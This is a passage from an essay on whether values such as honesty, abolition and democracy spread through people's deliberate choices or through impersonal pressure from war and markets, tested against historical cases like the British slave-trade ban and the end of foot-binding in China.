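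Enforcement can also preserve bad rules. Alexander imagined a country with two rules. Everyone must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because he expects the others to. No one can safely stop alone, so they need a way to stop together.

### Whether "people selected what they value" is empty

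Saying that honesty spread because people preferred it only repeats the fact that it spread, if its spread is the only evidence for the preference. The claim that the fittest survive faces the same objection, and the answer in both cases is that preference or fitness has to be a disposition that exists whether or not it shows in the outcome.

Economists have had a version of this dispute. Irving Fisher held that "each man acts as he desires", and a critic, Sweezy, objected that this is circular because we discover desires only through actions. The Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* replies that all human action has a motive, so desires must exist, and we can infer particular ones from what people do. This may save Fisher's maxim, but it doesn't help explain why honesty spread, because if we infer the desire for honesty from the choice of honest shops,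 we can't then use that desire to explain the choice.

Inferring desires from actions can also go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of preferences describes a dinner guest, Erna, who turns down an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Anyone who saw only her refusal might conclude that she didn't want the apple. Concluding from students' use of TikTok that they are glad it exists would be a similar mistake.

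The charge of emptiness is strongest against behaviourists, who treat preferences as only a description of what people choose. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the rival view that preferences are real states of mind, just as electrons are real although nobody sees them. On that view, a preference should show up in more than one setting. People who value honest dealing, for example, should say so when they have nothing to gain by it, pay for it in markets where it's expensive, and vote for it in secret.

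The claim that "people selected what they value" is therefore informative when such evidence could have contradicted it. In the experiment with students, for example, the claim that people use an app because they want it to exist was false for 60 per cent of TikTok users but held up much better for navigation apps.

### Whether older selection does the choosing

Even when independent evidence shows that people wanted honesty, we can still ask where that wish came from. Campbell, the psychologist who doubted the reach of foresight, gave an influential answer. The Principia Cybernetica Web lists the "vicarious selector" among the basic ideas of his theory of knowledge, along with blind variation and selective retention. Through blind variation and selective retention, trials made without foresight produce new knowledge because failures drop out and successes stay.

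A vicarious selector is a product of earlier selection that now does the selecting in its place. For example, if many animals die from eating poisonous plants, their descendants may inherit an aversion to bitter tastes and spit the plants out. The aversion then does the selecting that poisoning did before. Customers' dislike of cheats might work in the same way, if families that put up with cheating once did badly. Some people conclude that choice is never an independent force, because people who choose are only applying standards that earlier selection gave them.

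This argument also becomes empty if every standard must be the product of earlier selection, whatever its history, because no evidence could then count against it. *Universal Selection Theory* accepts that a selection theory of knowledge can be true by definition, and compares this with Campbell's bolder claim that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to every genuine increase in knowledge. Evidence could refute Campbell's claim, and some writers reject it even for science, one of its main applications. Christophe Heintz, for example, thinks Campbell's project is worth pursuing but criticises him for assuming that science changes by this process.

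Even if natural selection produced the customers' dislike of cheats, that dislike could still have an influence of its own today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes the evolution of the mechanisms people think with from the evolution of their theories. Natural selection produced the brain that does arithmetic, but it isn't the reason people believe that 91 is divisible by 7. Preferences can also guide choices that no longer bring the benefit they evolved for. A liking for sweetness probably helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, but it now leads people to choose drinks that contain almost no energy.

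Where a preference came from therefore doesn't determine whether it has an effect now. If honest shops would stop gaining once customers no longer minded cheats, then customers' dislike of cheats is still affecting which shops gain.

The regress argument is stronger when applied to the future, because selection may still be acting on the choosers. In the third row of the model, the cost is 0.10 and the preference, b, starts at 0.15. If people who care about honesty do worse for caring, so that b shrinks by a tenth each round, the honest share rises for only three rounds, and after twenty it is 30 per cent instead of 67. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a similar feedback, in which selection also acts on people's willingness to reward helpful AI systems.

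### Three tests

Three questions help to tell selection by choice from impersonal selection in a real case.

1. **Would the variant spread if nobody preferred it?** In the model, this means setting b to zero. Sunday opening would still spread, because it brings in trade. Esperanto would not, because few people would learn it unless they wanted to. A yes points to impersonal selection, though people may also happen to like a variant that would have won without them.

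2. **Does it persist against people's wishes?** The evidence has to come from what people would choose for everyone, because what each person does for himself already reflects the pressure he is under. TikTok persists against the wishes of many of its users. A yes means that most people's wishes don't explain why the variant lasts, but it doesn't identify the cause. That could be competition, fear of punishment, or a powerful few who want the variant to continue.

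3. **Could an agreement stop it?** An enforced agreement would end Sunday opening in the village, so the pressure there consists of the grocers' own choices. No agreement among farmers will stop a drought that ruins every village without a granary. Many cases are in between, because ending the pressure would take a wider agreement than anyone can enforce. If the next town refuses to close its supermarket on Sundays, the two grocers can do no more about it than the farmers can about the drought, unless someone finds a way to bring that town in.

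## Evidence that war and markets favour some values

A model of honest shops can show that competition can defeat people's preferences, but not how often this happens in real societies. To learn that, we need evidence on how often wars destroy peoples and markets close firms, and on whether the losers' values helped cause these losses.

### Survival, imitation and adaptation

A value can become more common through survival, when the people who hold it live longer, have more children or keep their group together while other groups break up. It can also spread through imitation, when outsiders copy the people who hold it, or through adaptation, when people change their conduct to suit new incentives and perhaps, years later, come to believe in what they are doing.

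Suppose a kingdom that prizes obedience defeats a neighbour that prizes independence. If the losers scatter and their customs die out, obedience prevails through survival. If a third kingdom sees the victory and starts teaching its sons to obey, obedience spreads by imitation. If conscripts in that kingdom obey only because officers flog anyone who doesn't, they have adapted their conduct but not yet their values.

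Selection through survival is usually impersonal, but a conqueror who kills people for their beliefs is choosing which values survive. Imitation is selection by choice if the third kingdom's ruler copies obedience because he admires it, but impersonal if he copies whatever the winner does. Chudek and colleagues report that young children prefer to learn from skilful people even after seeing them deceive someone on purpose, so admiration for success could easily spread values that nobody chose on their merits. Pressure to adapt is impersonal when it comes from rivals, but not when a parliament fines people to get the conduct it wants.

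### Hayek on successful groups

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued from about 1960 until his last book in 1988 that groups with better rules of conduct displace groups with worse ones, even if nobody knows why the rules help. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010), a sympathetic account, lists honesty, contract, trade, privacy and "several property", his term for private property, among these rules. Hayek regarded solidarity and altruism as instincts left over from life in small bands, and thought they would destroy a large society if people applied them to everyone.

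Hayek's theory mixes survival with imitation. In 1960 he wrote of people imitating successful institutions and habits, and in 1967 of groups displacing other groups. The difference affects his conclusion that traditions can hold more wisdom than any individual's reason. If a town copies its neighbour's contract law because the merchants there are getting rich, the townspeople may understand well what the law does for merchants. In that case, much of what Hayek credited to tradition is due to reason.

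Hayek's critics have called the theory bizarre, crude and dogmatic. Miller complained in 1989 that it is fatalistic, since it leaves a reformer nothing to do but wait and see. Others, including Vanberg, held that it abandons the principle that explanations of society should start from individuals. That objection raises a real difficulty, because a rule can help a group while harming each person who keeps it. The biologist George Williams illustrated this in 1966 with a bird that calls out when a hawk approaches. Its flock does better than flocks without such a bird, but the silent birds within the flock are more likely to survive.

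Competition between groups can still make bravery more common, even though brave men die more often. Suppose two villages have 100 men each, and 80 per cent of the men are brave in one and 20 per cent in the other. Because of the extra deaths, these shares fall to 78 and 18 per cent in the next generation. But the braver village wins land and grows to 130 men, while the other shrinks to 70. The brave now make up (0.78 × 130 + 0.18 × 70) ÷ 200, or 57 per cent of all the men, up from 50, even though their share fell in both villages.

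This works only while the villages stay different. Conquerors who take wives from the defeated soon mix the genes of the two villages, but newcomers can learn local customs, so the cultural difference may last. This is the main reason defenders of group selection think it acts more strongly on culture than on genes. But none of this shows that honesty or private property spread by conquest. We can't tell from a rule's age whether it ever helped anyone win, and Hayek gave no count of how often groups fail.

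### How often groups disappear

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how often groups went extinct in New Guinea, where anthropologists had recorded warfare among many small societies. Depending on the region, roughly 2 to 31 per cent of groups disappeared each generation. A group could disappear without most of its members dying, because survivors often fled and joined relatives or allies elsewhere. Soltis and his co-authors concluded that a single custom that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such extinctions.

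A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose 10 per cent of the groups without the custom disappear each generation, none of the groups with it do, and the remaining groups fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a group has the custom then rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, each generation. To go from 10 per cent of groups to 90 per cent, the odds must rise 81-fold, which takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With 20 per cent disappearing, it takes about 500 years. Real cases would be slower, because some groups with the custom would also fail and some without it would fail for unrelated reasons.

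Group extinction is therefore too slow to explain a change in values that took a century, but it could explain some of the changes since people began to farm. The estimate is based on a few decades of records from each of a handful of regions, so the true rates could be quite different. More importantly, it is an estimate of how fast a custom could spread this way, and includes no example of one that did.

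Imitation could work much faster, since a group can copy a successful neighbour without anyone fleeing. But Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a winner's traits, and that group selection may not explain why they take one and leave another. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people combine a new faith with parts of their old one. The outcome of a war would not explain, for instance, why a defeated people accepted the winner's god but kept its own ideas about marriage.

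Some field evidence goes against the theory more directly. In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila reports on fieldwork in two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side. The results did not support two of the theory's central predictions, one of them that the cultural group is the unit that evolves. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), who support the theory, concede that competition between tribes cannot by itself explain human cooperation, because there is much conflict within tribes and people also cooperate on scales far larger than the tribe.

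### Cavalry, iron and large states

War may have acted more strongly on states than on villages. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation divides the land into squares, and each farming square starts as a separate small society. Societies can gain or lose "ultrasocial" traits, the norms and institutions that let large numbers of strangers live under one government. These traits are hard to maintain, so societies tend to lose them, but they also help to win wars, and a winner may impose its traits on the land it takes. Wars become more intense as chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe.

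The simulated states appeared in much the same places and centuries as the real ones. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the historical map, against 16 per cent for a version without the spread of military technology, which is impressive for such a simple model. But the ultrasocial traits are an assumption, and nobody measured them in real societies. The map would look the same whether the winners trusted strangers more, obeyed more readily or just collected taxes better. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) later used statistics instead of a simulation to link the rise of large societies to the same part of the world.

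In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared war with other explanations for why societies became complex. They used Seshat, a databank of world history, with records on 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The sample covers 35 areas in ten regions of the world, and each region includes places where complex societies arose early, late and in between. For each century, the researchers tested which of 17 factors predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government a hundred years later, trying more than 100,000 combinations of factors.

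The joint spread of iron and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor of all three outcomes. How productive farming was and how long ago it began also mattered, as did the general sophistication of weapons and armour. Trade, irrigation, public works and belief in moralizing gods had no consistent effect. In the fitted equation for size, the arrival of both iron and cavalry roughly doubles a society's size over the following century (an increase of 0.32 points, where one point means a tenfold increase). In each major region of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The same thing happened much faster in Hawaii. Several chiefdoms shared the islands until Western weapons arrived, and King Kamehameha I soon used those weapons to unite the archipelago.

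The best models explain around 90 per cent of the variation, partly because a society that is large in one century is usually still large in the next. Without the terms that capture this persistence, they explain 58 to 71 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of the cavalry-and-iron measure could come from food, because iron tools also raised harvests.

Other researchers object to the method, which treats one thing as a cause of another if earlier values of the first improve predictions of the second. Economists call this Granger causality. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues argued, about a related Seshat study, that better predictions are not enough to establish causes. Turchin replied that they lacked the expertise to judge it. His reply doesn't rule out the possibility that cavalry arrived together with something else that Seshat measures badly, such as new trade routes. Other quantitative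 research can't settle the matter yet, because most of it uses the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

### From large states to moral values

Among the Seshat studies, the one on moralizing religions comes closest to studying values, rather than size, hierarchy or government. In these religions, gods or other supernatural forces punish people for wronging one another. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Turchin works, warfare played a major part in the rise of both complex societies and moralizing religions, and resources played a smaller part. The two go together because they share these causes, and neither seems to have produced the other. If so, war has favoured a moral belief as well as a form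 of government.

An earlier Seshat paper shows how fragile such findings can be. It concluded in 2019 that moralizing gods came after complex societies. Beheim (2019) and co-authors found that it had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence of their absence. Small early societies left few records, so this made the gods look late. When Beheim and co-authors treated the gaps more cautiously, they found that moralizing gods appeared before writing and before the big increases in complexity, and that the original dates were 600 to 1,400 years too late on average. The Seshat authors retracted their paper in 2021. Edward Slingerland and others also criticised how research assistants and experts had gathered the data, and Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended the databank against them in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. The later finding about war also depends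 on dating beliefs in societies that wrote little or nothing down.

By contrast, one study found no clear sign that war favours particular norms about whom one may kill in war, though we might expect it to if war selects for values. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, coded ethnographic and historical sources on 73 societies. Larger and more centralised societies were not clearly more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately, and such killing was not strongly related to conquest or territorial expansion. The study compares societies but doesn't follow them through time, so it could miss a change that affected all of them. Even so, if harsher or more restrained peoples regularly won, we would expect the expanding societies to show some sign of it.

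The evidence for group competition is therefore strongest for the ability to organise and fight, weaker for religion, and almost absent for this norm of conduct. War probably favoured the values that large armies and governments needed, but historians have not yet measured which values those were.

### Energy and ways of living

The historian Ian Morris makes a bolder claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), that the way a society captures energy largely determines which values prevail in it. Foragers rarely captured more than about 10,000 kilocalories per person a day, including food, fuel and all other uses, while Americans around the year 2000 captured about 230,000. In his account, each source of energy supports a certain population density, which favours certain kinds of organisation, which in turn make certain values more successful.

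Foragers move about and own little, so they have little use for kings or rich men. They value equality but tolerate much violence. Farming societies need people to accept landlords, rulers and the authority of husbands, and most of their members came to see this hierarchy as right. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, educated workers. These societies favour political and gender equality, tolerate moderate differences in wealth, and strongly disapprove of violence.

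Morris relies on all three routes: survival, when farmers displaced foragers from most good land; copying, when poorer countries adopted the institutions of industrial ones; and adaptation, when a family sends its daughters to school because an office will pay them well. The correlation between energy and values cannot show how much each route contributed. It also rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to, because industrial societies traded with, conquered and copied one another. Equality between the sexes could have spread through British and American influence as well as through the use of coal.

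Morris's book includes replies from critics, among them the classicist Richard Seaford, who pointed to ancient Athens, a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves as equals. Morris could answer that Athens was small, relied on trade and kept slaves, but every such exception makes "farming" a weaker predictor of values. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that people hold values because they believe them to be true, and would stop if they saw those values only as useful for farming. She suggested that people may have some ability to see what is right, which hierarchical societies distort. Her objection concerns what justifies a value, which Morris's evidence cannot settle, but it also bears on what causes people to hold one. If people can recognise bad arguments for hierarchy, their criticism can influence values in a way that energy capture does not explain.

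The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow attacked the idea of fixed stages in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They described foragers on the north-west coast of North America who kept slaves, and neighbouring foragers in California who largely rejected slavery. They thought the Californians had deliberately chosen to differ from the people to the north. Morris (2022), in *Stop Making Sense*, called the book the most extended and detailed rebuttal of such evolutionary theories this century, though he defended the sequence of foraging, farming and fossil fuels. The contrast between the two regions is a problem for his thesis, because foraging alone did not determine whether people accepted slavery. The thesis is easier to defend as a claim about averages over thousands of years, which leaves any one society a good deal of room for choice.

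### Markets and the conduct of firms

Firms fail far more often than states, so markets should be a better place to look for selection. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets select firms by their profits, whatever their managers intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an observer who knows this can predict which road will still have travellers on it. In the same way, economists can predict which kinds of firm will last without knowing what their managers were thinking.

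Alchian also gave imitation a large role, because managers who cannot tell what will be profitable tend to copy firms that are doing well. His argument leaves room for owners to act on their values, since a firm needs some profit to survive but not the largest possible profit. An owner with a comfortable margin can afford scruples that reduce profit. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that comparing firms to organisms leaves out the people who run them and what they want. Alchian's logic is hard to fault, but his argument is a thought experiment, with no data on how quickly markets remove firms or what those firms valued.

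Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to ethics in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). He discussed child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He argued that competition can produce these practices, which people often blame on greed, even if nobody is unusually greedy. If one carpet workshop hires children at half an adult's wage and lowers its prices, its rivals are in the same position as the grocers who opened on Sundays. Impersonal market pressure leads some owners to adapt by hiring children too, and it may put those who refuse out of business.

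Corruption works in much the same way. If an official takes a bribe to let one importer pay less duty, that importer's honest competitors have higher costs. A company that exaggerates its earnings can likewise raise money more cheaply than an honest one. Shleifer expected competition to make societies richer, and richer people to spend more on ethical conduct, so he did not conclude that competition is bad for morals overall. In the terms of the model with honest shops, competition makes a value more expensive to hold now but may strengthen people's preference for it later. Shleifer's examples show how the pressure works, but he picked them because they fit, so they don't establish whether competition worsens conduct in most markets.

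### Experiments on competition

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) examined that general question in an unusually large experiment. Earlier work had given conflicting answers. In one well-known study, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but later experiments cast doubt on how to interpret this result. Huber and colleagues therefore invited research teams to design their own tests. Ninety-five teams submitted a design, the organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to a design and to either its competitive or its non-competitive version.

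In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival, and the researchers measured how much they exaggerated. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Across all the designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations, nine measured generosity to other players and four measured something else.

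Competition made conduct slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the non-competitive version behaves better than a random person from the competitive version about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The effect shrank to −0.066 after allowing for four designs in which people dropped out of the two versions at different rates. It did not meet even the researchers' looser threshold for evidence in the half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly.

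Results also varied across the designs far more than chance would explain. Four showed a clear harmful effect and one a clear beneficial effect. Huber and colleagues calculated that a single design picked at random could easily give any result between −0.48 and 0.31. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might have concluded either that competition makes people behave less morally or that it makes them behave more morally.

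These results concern only adaptation. No participants went bankrupt or were replaced, and none copied a winner over many years, so any change would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The participants were also strangers online who stood to lose only 70 pence, whereas Shleifer's workshop owners would face losing their livelihoods. A weak effect on people's conduct over a few minutes is therefore compatible with a strong effect on which firms survive over twenty years.

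One of the 45 teams looked separately at the winners and losers of a number-guessing game. The Conversation (2023) reports that the losers became 0.34 standard deviations more dishonest, while the winners did not change. The team had not planned this analysis, and nobody has yet repeated it. If the result holds up, falling behind may reduce honesty more than competition itself does.

Competition between teams may have a different effect from competition between individuals. In *The Origins of Human Prosociality* (2018), Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele found that people who work in more competitive industries trust others more. Trust also rose in American states where competition increased, and among workers who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, people became more trusting when their groups faced stronger competition. We would expect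 this from the example of the two villages, because a firm with many rivals is unlikely to survive if its workers cheat one another.

The paper presents its findings as support for group selection, but the workers who changed industry don't fit that description very well. They became more trusting within their own careers, so they adapted or learned from their new colleagues, and this didn't require any firm to fail. Selection among firms may explain why the competitive industries had trusting workplaces for them to join, though a survey of workers can't confirm it. In the American states, trust may also have risen because business was improving. The laboratory result is harder to explain away because the researchers decided who faced more competition.

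## Historical tests in abolition, foot-binding and democracy

People often attribute three large changes of the past 250 years to moral choice: the end of the Atlantic slave trade, the end of foot-binding in China, and the spread of democracy and liberal values. War and markets played a part in all three, so competition may have caused what people attribute to choice. For each change, we can ask who chose it, what they gave up, who was forced to follow, and whether competition favoured the result anyway.

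### Whether slavery was already failing

In 1807 the British Parliament banned the slave trade, and in 1833 it voted to free about 800,000 people enslaved in British colonies. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic interest explains both decisions. In his account, as set out in an essay in The New York Review of Books, the sugar islands had been declining since the American War of Independence. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they grew more sugar than their protected market in Britain could take. As Britain moved towards free trade, the islands became a burden. If Williams was right, slavery ended through impersonal selection and would have ended even without the abolitionists.

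Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, tested this against overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also used. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s, and the colonies' long decline began well after 1807, once the ban on the slave trade had cut off their supply of labour. British ships were carrying about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Drescher used "econocide" to describe what Parliament did to this thriving business.

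Most historians now accept that the colonies were not in decline in 1807. The essay in The New York Review of Books points out that nobody has explained why so many people at the time thought they were. Members of Parliament who believed this would have expected abolition to be cheap. But opponents of abolition energetically publicised its costs, so it's unlikely that many members voted for it without knowing about them.

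Economic change may still have helped turn British elites against slavery. The historian David Eltis agrees that slavery was profitable, but he notes that British employers were coming to rely on wages, because people worked harder when they could buy sugar, tobacco and cotton. An elite that had stopped believing in forced labour at home may have found it easier to condemn it abroad. If so, capitalism strengthened the preference against slavery while also making slavery more profitable.

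### What abolition cost Britain

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. For comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid in the late twentieth century, gave about 0.8 per cent of its national income with no commercial conditions.

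The estimate of 1.8 per cent is uncertain. Its largest items, the lost slave trade and its supplies (0.55 percentage points) and lost exports to the West Indies (0.54), depend on guesses about what Britain would have sold if it had kept importing slaves. Ships, diplomats and courts account for only 0.05 points. The listed items also add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.8. Even if the true figure were much lower, abolition would still have been a sacrifice. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

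Britain lost heavily to its competitors in the sugar market. Over the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world output dropped from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

Britain as a whole, however, did not fall behind. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year and permanently gives up 1.8 per cent of its income, it reaches each level of wealth only about eleven months late. Unlike the honest shops' loss in the two-step model, this loss does not build up over time. Britain could therefore afford abolition, even though it ruined many of its planters.

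### Who chose abolition

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly any acted on that belief before the 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, the historian Christopher Brown describes people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution helped turn belief into action. Britons and colonists had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain's defeat, opposing the slave trade offered Britain a way to recover some moral standing. He did not think the movement was inevitable.

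According to Kaufmann and Pape, the abolition movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system that also oppressed Dissenters. Concern for distant strangers apparently motivated them less than the wish to reform their own country.

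The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807, so they needed allies. They found allies through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who care little about a moral cause adopt it because they need the support or the good name that comes with it. Abolition bills failed narrowly in the House of Commons six times between 1795 and 1805, partly because the French Revolution had made reform look dangerous. The cause's prospects then improved by luck, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died and a government determined to pass abolition took office. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the voters in a closely divided country, and few governments dared to offend them.

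In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the historian Robin Blackburn puts more weight on war and empire. By 1807 the British navy had no serious rival, and Britain was in effect an ally of Haiti, which former slaves had founded after defeating Napoleon's attempt to enslave them again. The United States was about to ban slave imports, and British leaders did not want Americans to get credit for acting first. These circumstances help to explain the vote in 1807, but not why Britain kept paying for abolition for another sixty years. The enslaved people of Haiti also chose abolition, and they suffered far more for it than British taxpayers did.

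In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition as evidence that the world's values depend partly on chance and on small groups of campaigners. He thinks slavery could plausibly have survived into a world with modern technology. The six narrow defeats support his view on the timing of abolition, but whether slavery would have lasted is harder to judge. It was still flourishing in Cuba, Brazil and the American South around 1860, so markets were not about to end it, and France restored slavery in 1802 after abolishing it in the 1790s. But France abolished it again in 1848, in a revolution that owed little to British campaigners. Abolition probably needed a political movement, though perhaps not the British one.

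### How naval force spread the choice

When British ships left the slave trade, others took their place. Most Atlantic powers agreed in principle to end the trade, but few let the Royal Navy search their ships, so slavers sailed under flags that still protected them. The two grocers have the same problem when the supermarket in the next town opens on Sundays.

Britain responded with bribes, treaties and eventually military force. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that over 14 per cent of the British fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak around 1850. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly. Eltis estimated that about 2.25 million Africans still reached the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and that some 290,000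 more would have done so without British pressure.

Britain had more effect when it coerced governments. In June 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil, then the largest remaining market, acted to end its slave imports. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic trade. Governments could also act in anticipation of such pressure. Denmark decided in the 1790s to give up its own small slave trade, partly because its ministers expected Britain and France to abolish theirs and then press smaller countries to do the same.

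Gwee and Tan also studied the votes in Parliament on withdrawing the patrols, and found that ideology explained them best. So this was selection by choice, but the choice was made by Britons and forced on Brazilians. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the treaties against the slave trade as one of the first international systems for enforcing a humanitarian norm by military means. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly.

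### Pledges and cotton in the end of foot-binding

For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet tightly enough to bend the toes under and break the arch. The girls had no say. Their mothers, most of whom had gone through it themselves, usually decided. The custom lasted about a thousand years, then collapsed within a few decades.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explained both facts by treating foot-binding as a convention. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone would spoil its daughter's marriage prospects, even if every other family disliked the custom too. From the 1870s on, missionaries and then Chinese reformers set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with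 bound feet.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second promise matters. Suppose parents value a good marriage at 10 and count the harm of binding as 4. A daughter's chance of a good marriage is the share of families that would accept her, and s is the share that have taken the pledge. The two options are then worth:

- binding: 10(1 − s) − 4
- natural feet: 10s

If nobody has pledged, binding is worth 6 and natural feet are worth nothing, so everyone binds. Once more than 30 per cent of families have pledged, natural feet become the better option. If members promised to accept brides with natural feet but didn't refuse bound ones, binding would always be worth 6 and the threshold would be 60 per cent. The 30 per cent threshold applies to the families among whom an association's members look for matches, not to all of China.

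A promise alone failed the grocers because each could gain by breaking it. But once enough families have agreed to stop foot-binding, none gains by going back to it, which would explain why the change was so fast. Mackie cited figures from Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, where foot-binding fell from 99 per cent of girls in 1889 to practically none by 1919.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates explained foot-binding differently in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They interviewed more than 1,800 elderly women from Chinese villages and found that girls who had done hand labour such as spinning were more likely to have had bound feet. A girl who could hardly walk would sit still and spin, and her yarn brought in money. Factory yarn and cloth later made this work nearly worthless, so families lost a reason to bind. On this account, market competition ended foot-binding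 and would have done so without any change in moral opinion.

Their evidence covers ordinary villagers, whom reformers' pamphlets may never have reached. It also relies on what women remembered many decades later. Factory cloth and reforming ideas often arrived by the same railways, so their effects are hard to separate. The value of spinning also doesn't explain why families used a method as drastic as foot-binding to keep a girl in her seat.

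Both accounts could be partly right. In the example, if a bound daughter's spinning adds 3 to the value of binding, the share of families that must pledge rises from 30 to 45 per cent. Cheap factory yarn would lower the required share again, so a campaign that had failed for years might suddenly succeed. Governments also intervened. The imperial court urged people to give up the custom in 1902, the new republic banned it in 1912, and some provincial officials later fined families that continued it. We therefore can't treat even the pledge associations as clear evidence that people changed a custom by agreement alone.

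### Why industrial societies became democratic

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) asks whether democracy will last. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and democracy became common only in the last 200. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed. For example, some Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and disappeared over a similar period.

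His explanation draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that democracy depends partly on how hard elites resist it. In a farming society the rich own land, which poor voters would want to divide among themselves. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also benefit from public schools, so they have less to fear from voters. Refusing workers the vote also becomes riskier, because they live close together in cities, can strike, and serve in mass armies.

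On this account, ordinary people demanded democracy and elites gave way because they would have lost too much by resisting. Peasants may have wanted a say just as much as factory workers did, but had less power to insist on it. Some countries had no choice at first, such as West Germany and Japan, where the victors of the Second World War oversaw the new institutions. Group competition may also have helped democracy spread, since democracies won the largest wars of the twentieth century, though with dictatorships among their allies.

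Garfinkel worries that automation could undo these conditions. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force if machines did nearly all the work and could also put down protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters who lived on welfare payments. He first gave an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming humans still exist and largely govern themselves. He later lowered this to 65 per cent and called the number mostly made up.

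The historical part of the argument depends on which societies we count. If we include the foragers who lived before states existed, many of whom seem to have made decisions by consensus, dictatorship looks less like the normal human condition. If we count only industrial states, there is no long record of dictatorship to return to. As Garfinkel admits, the economic theory also can't explain why India has long been a democracy and China has not.

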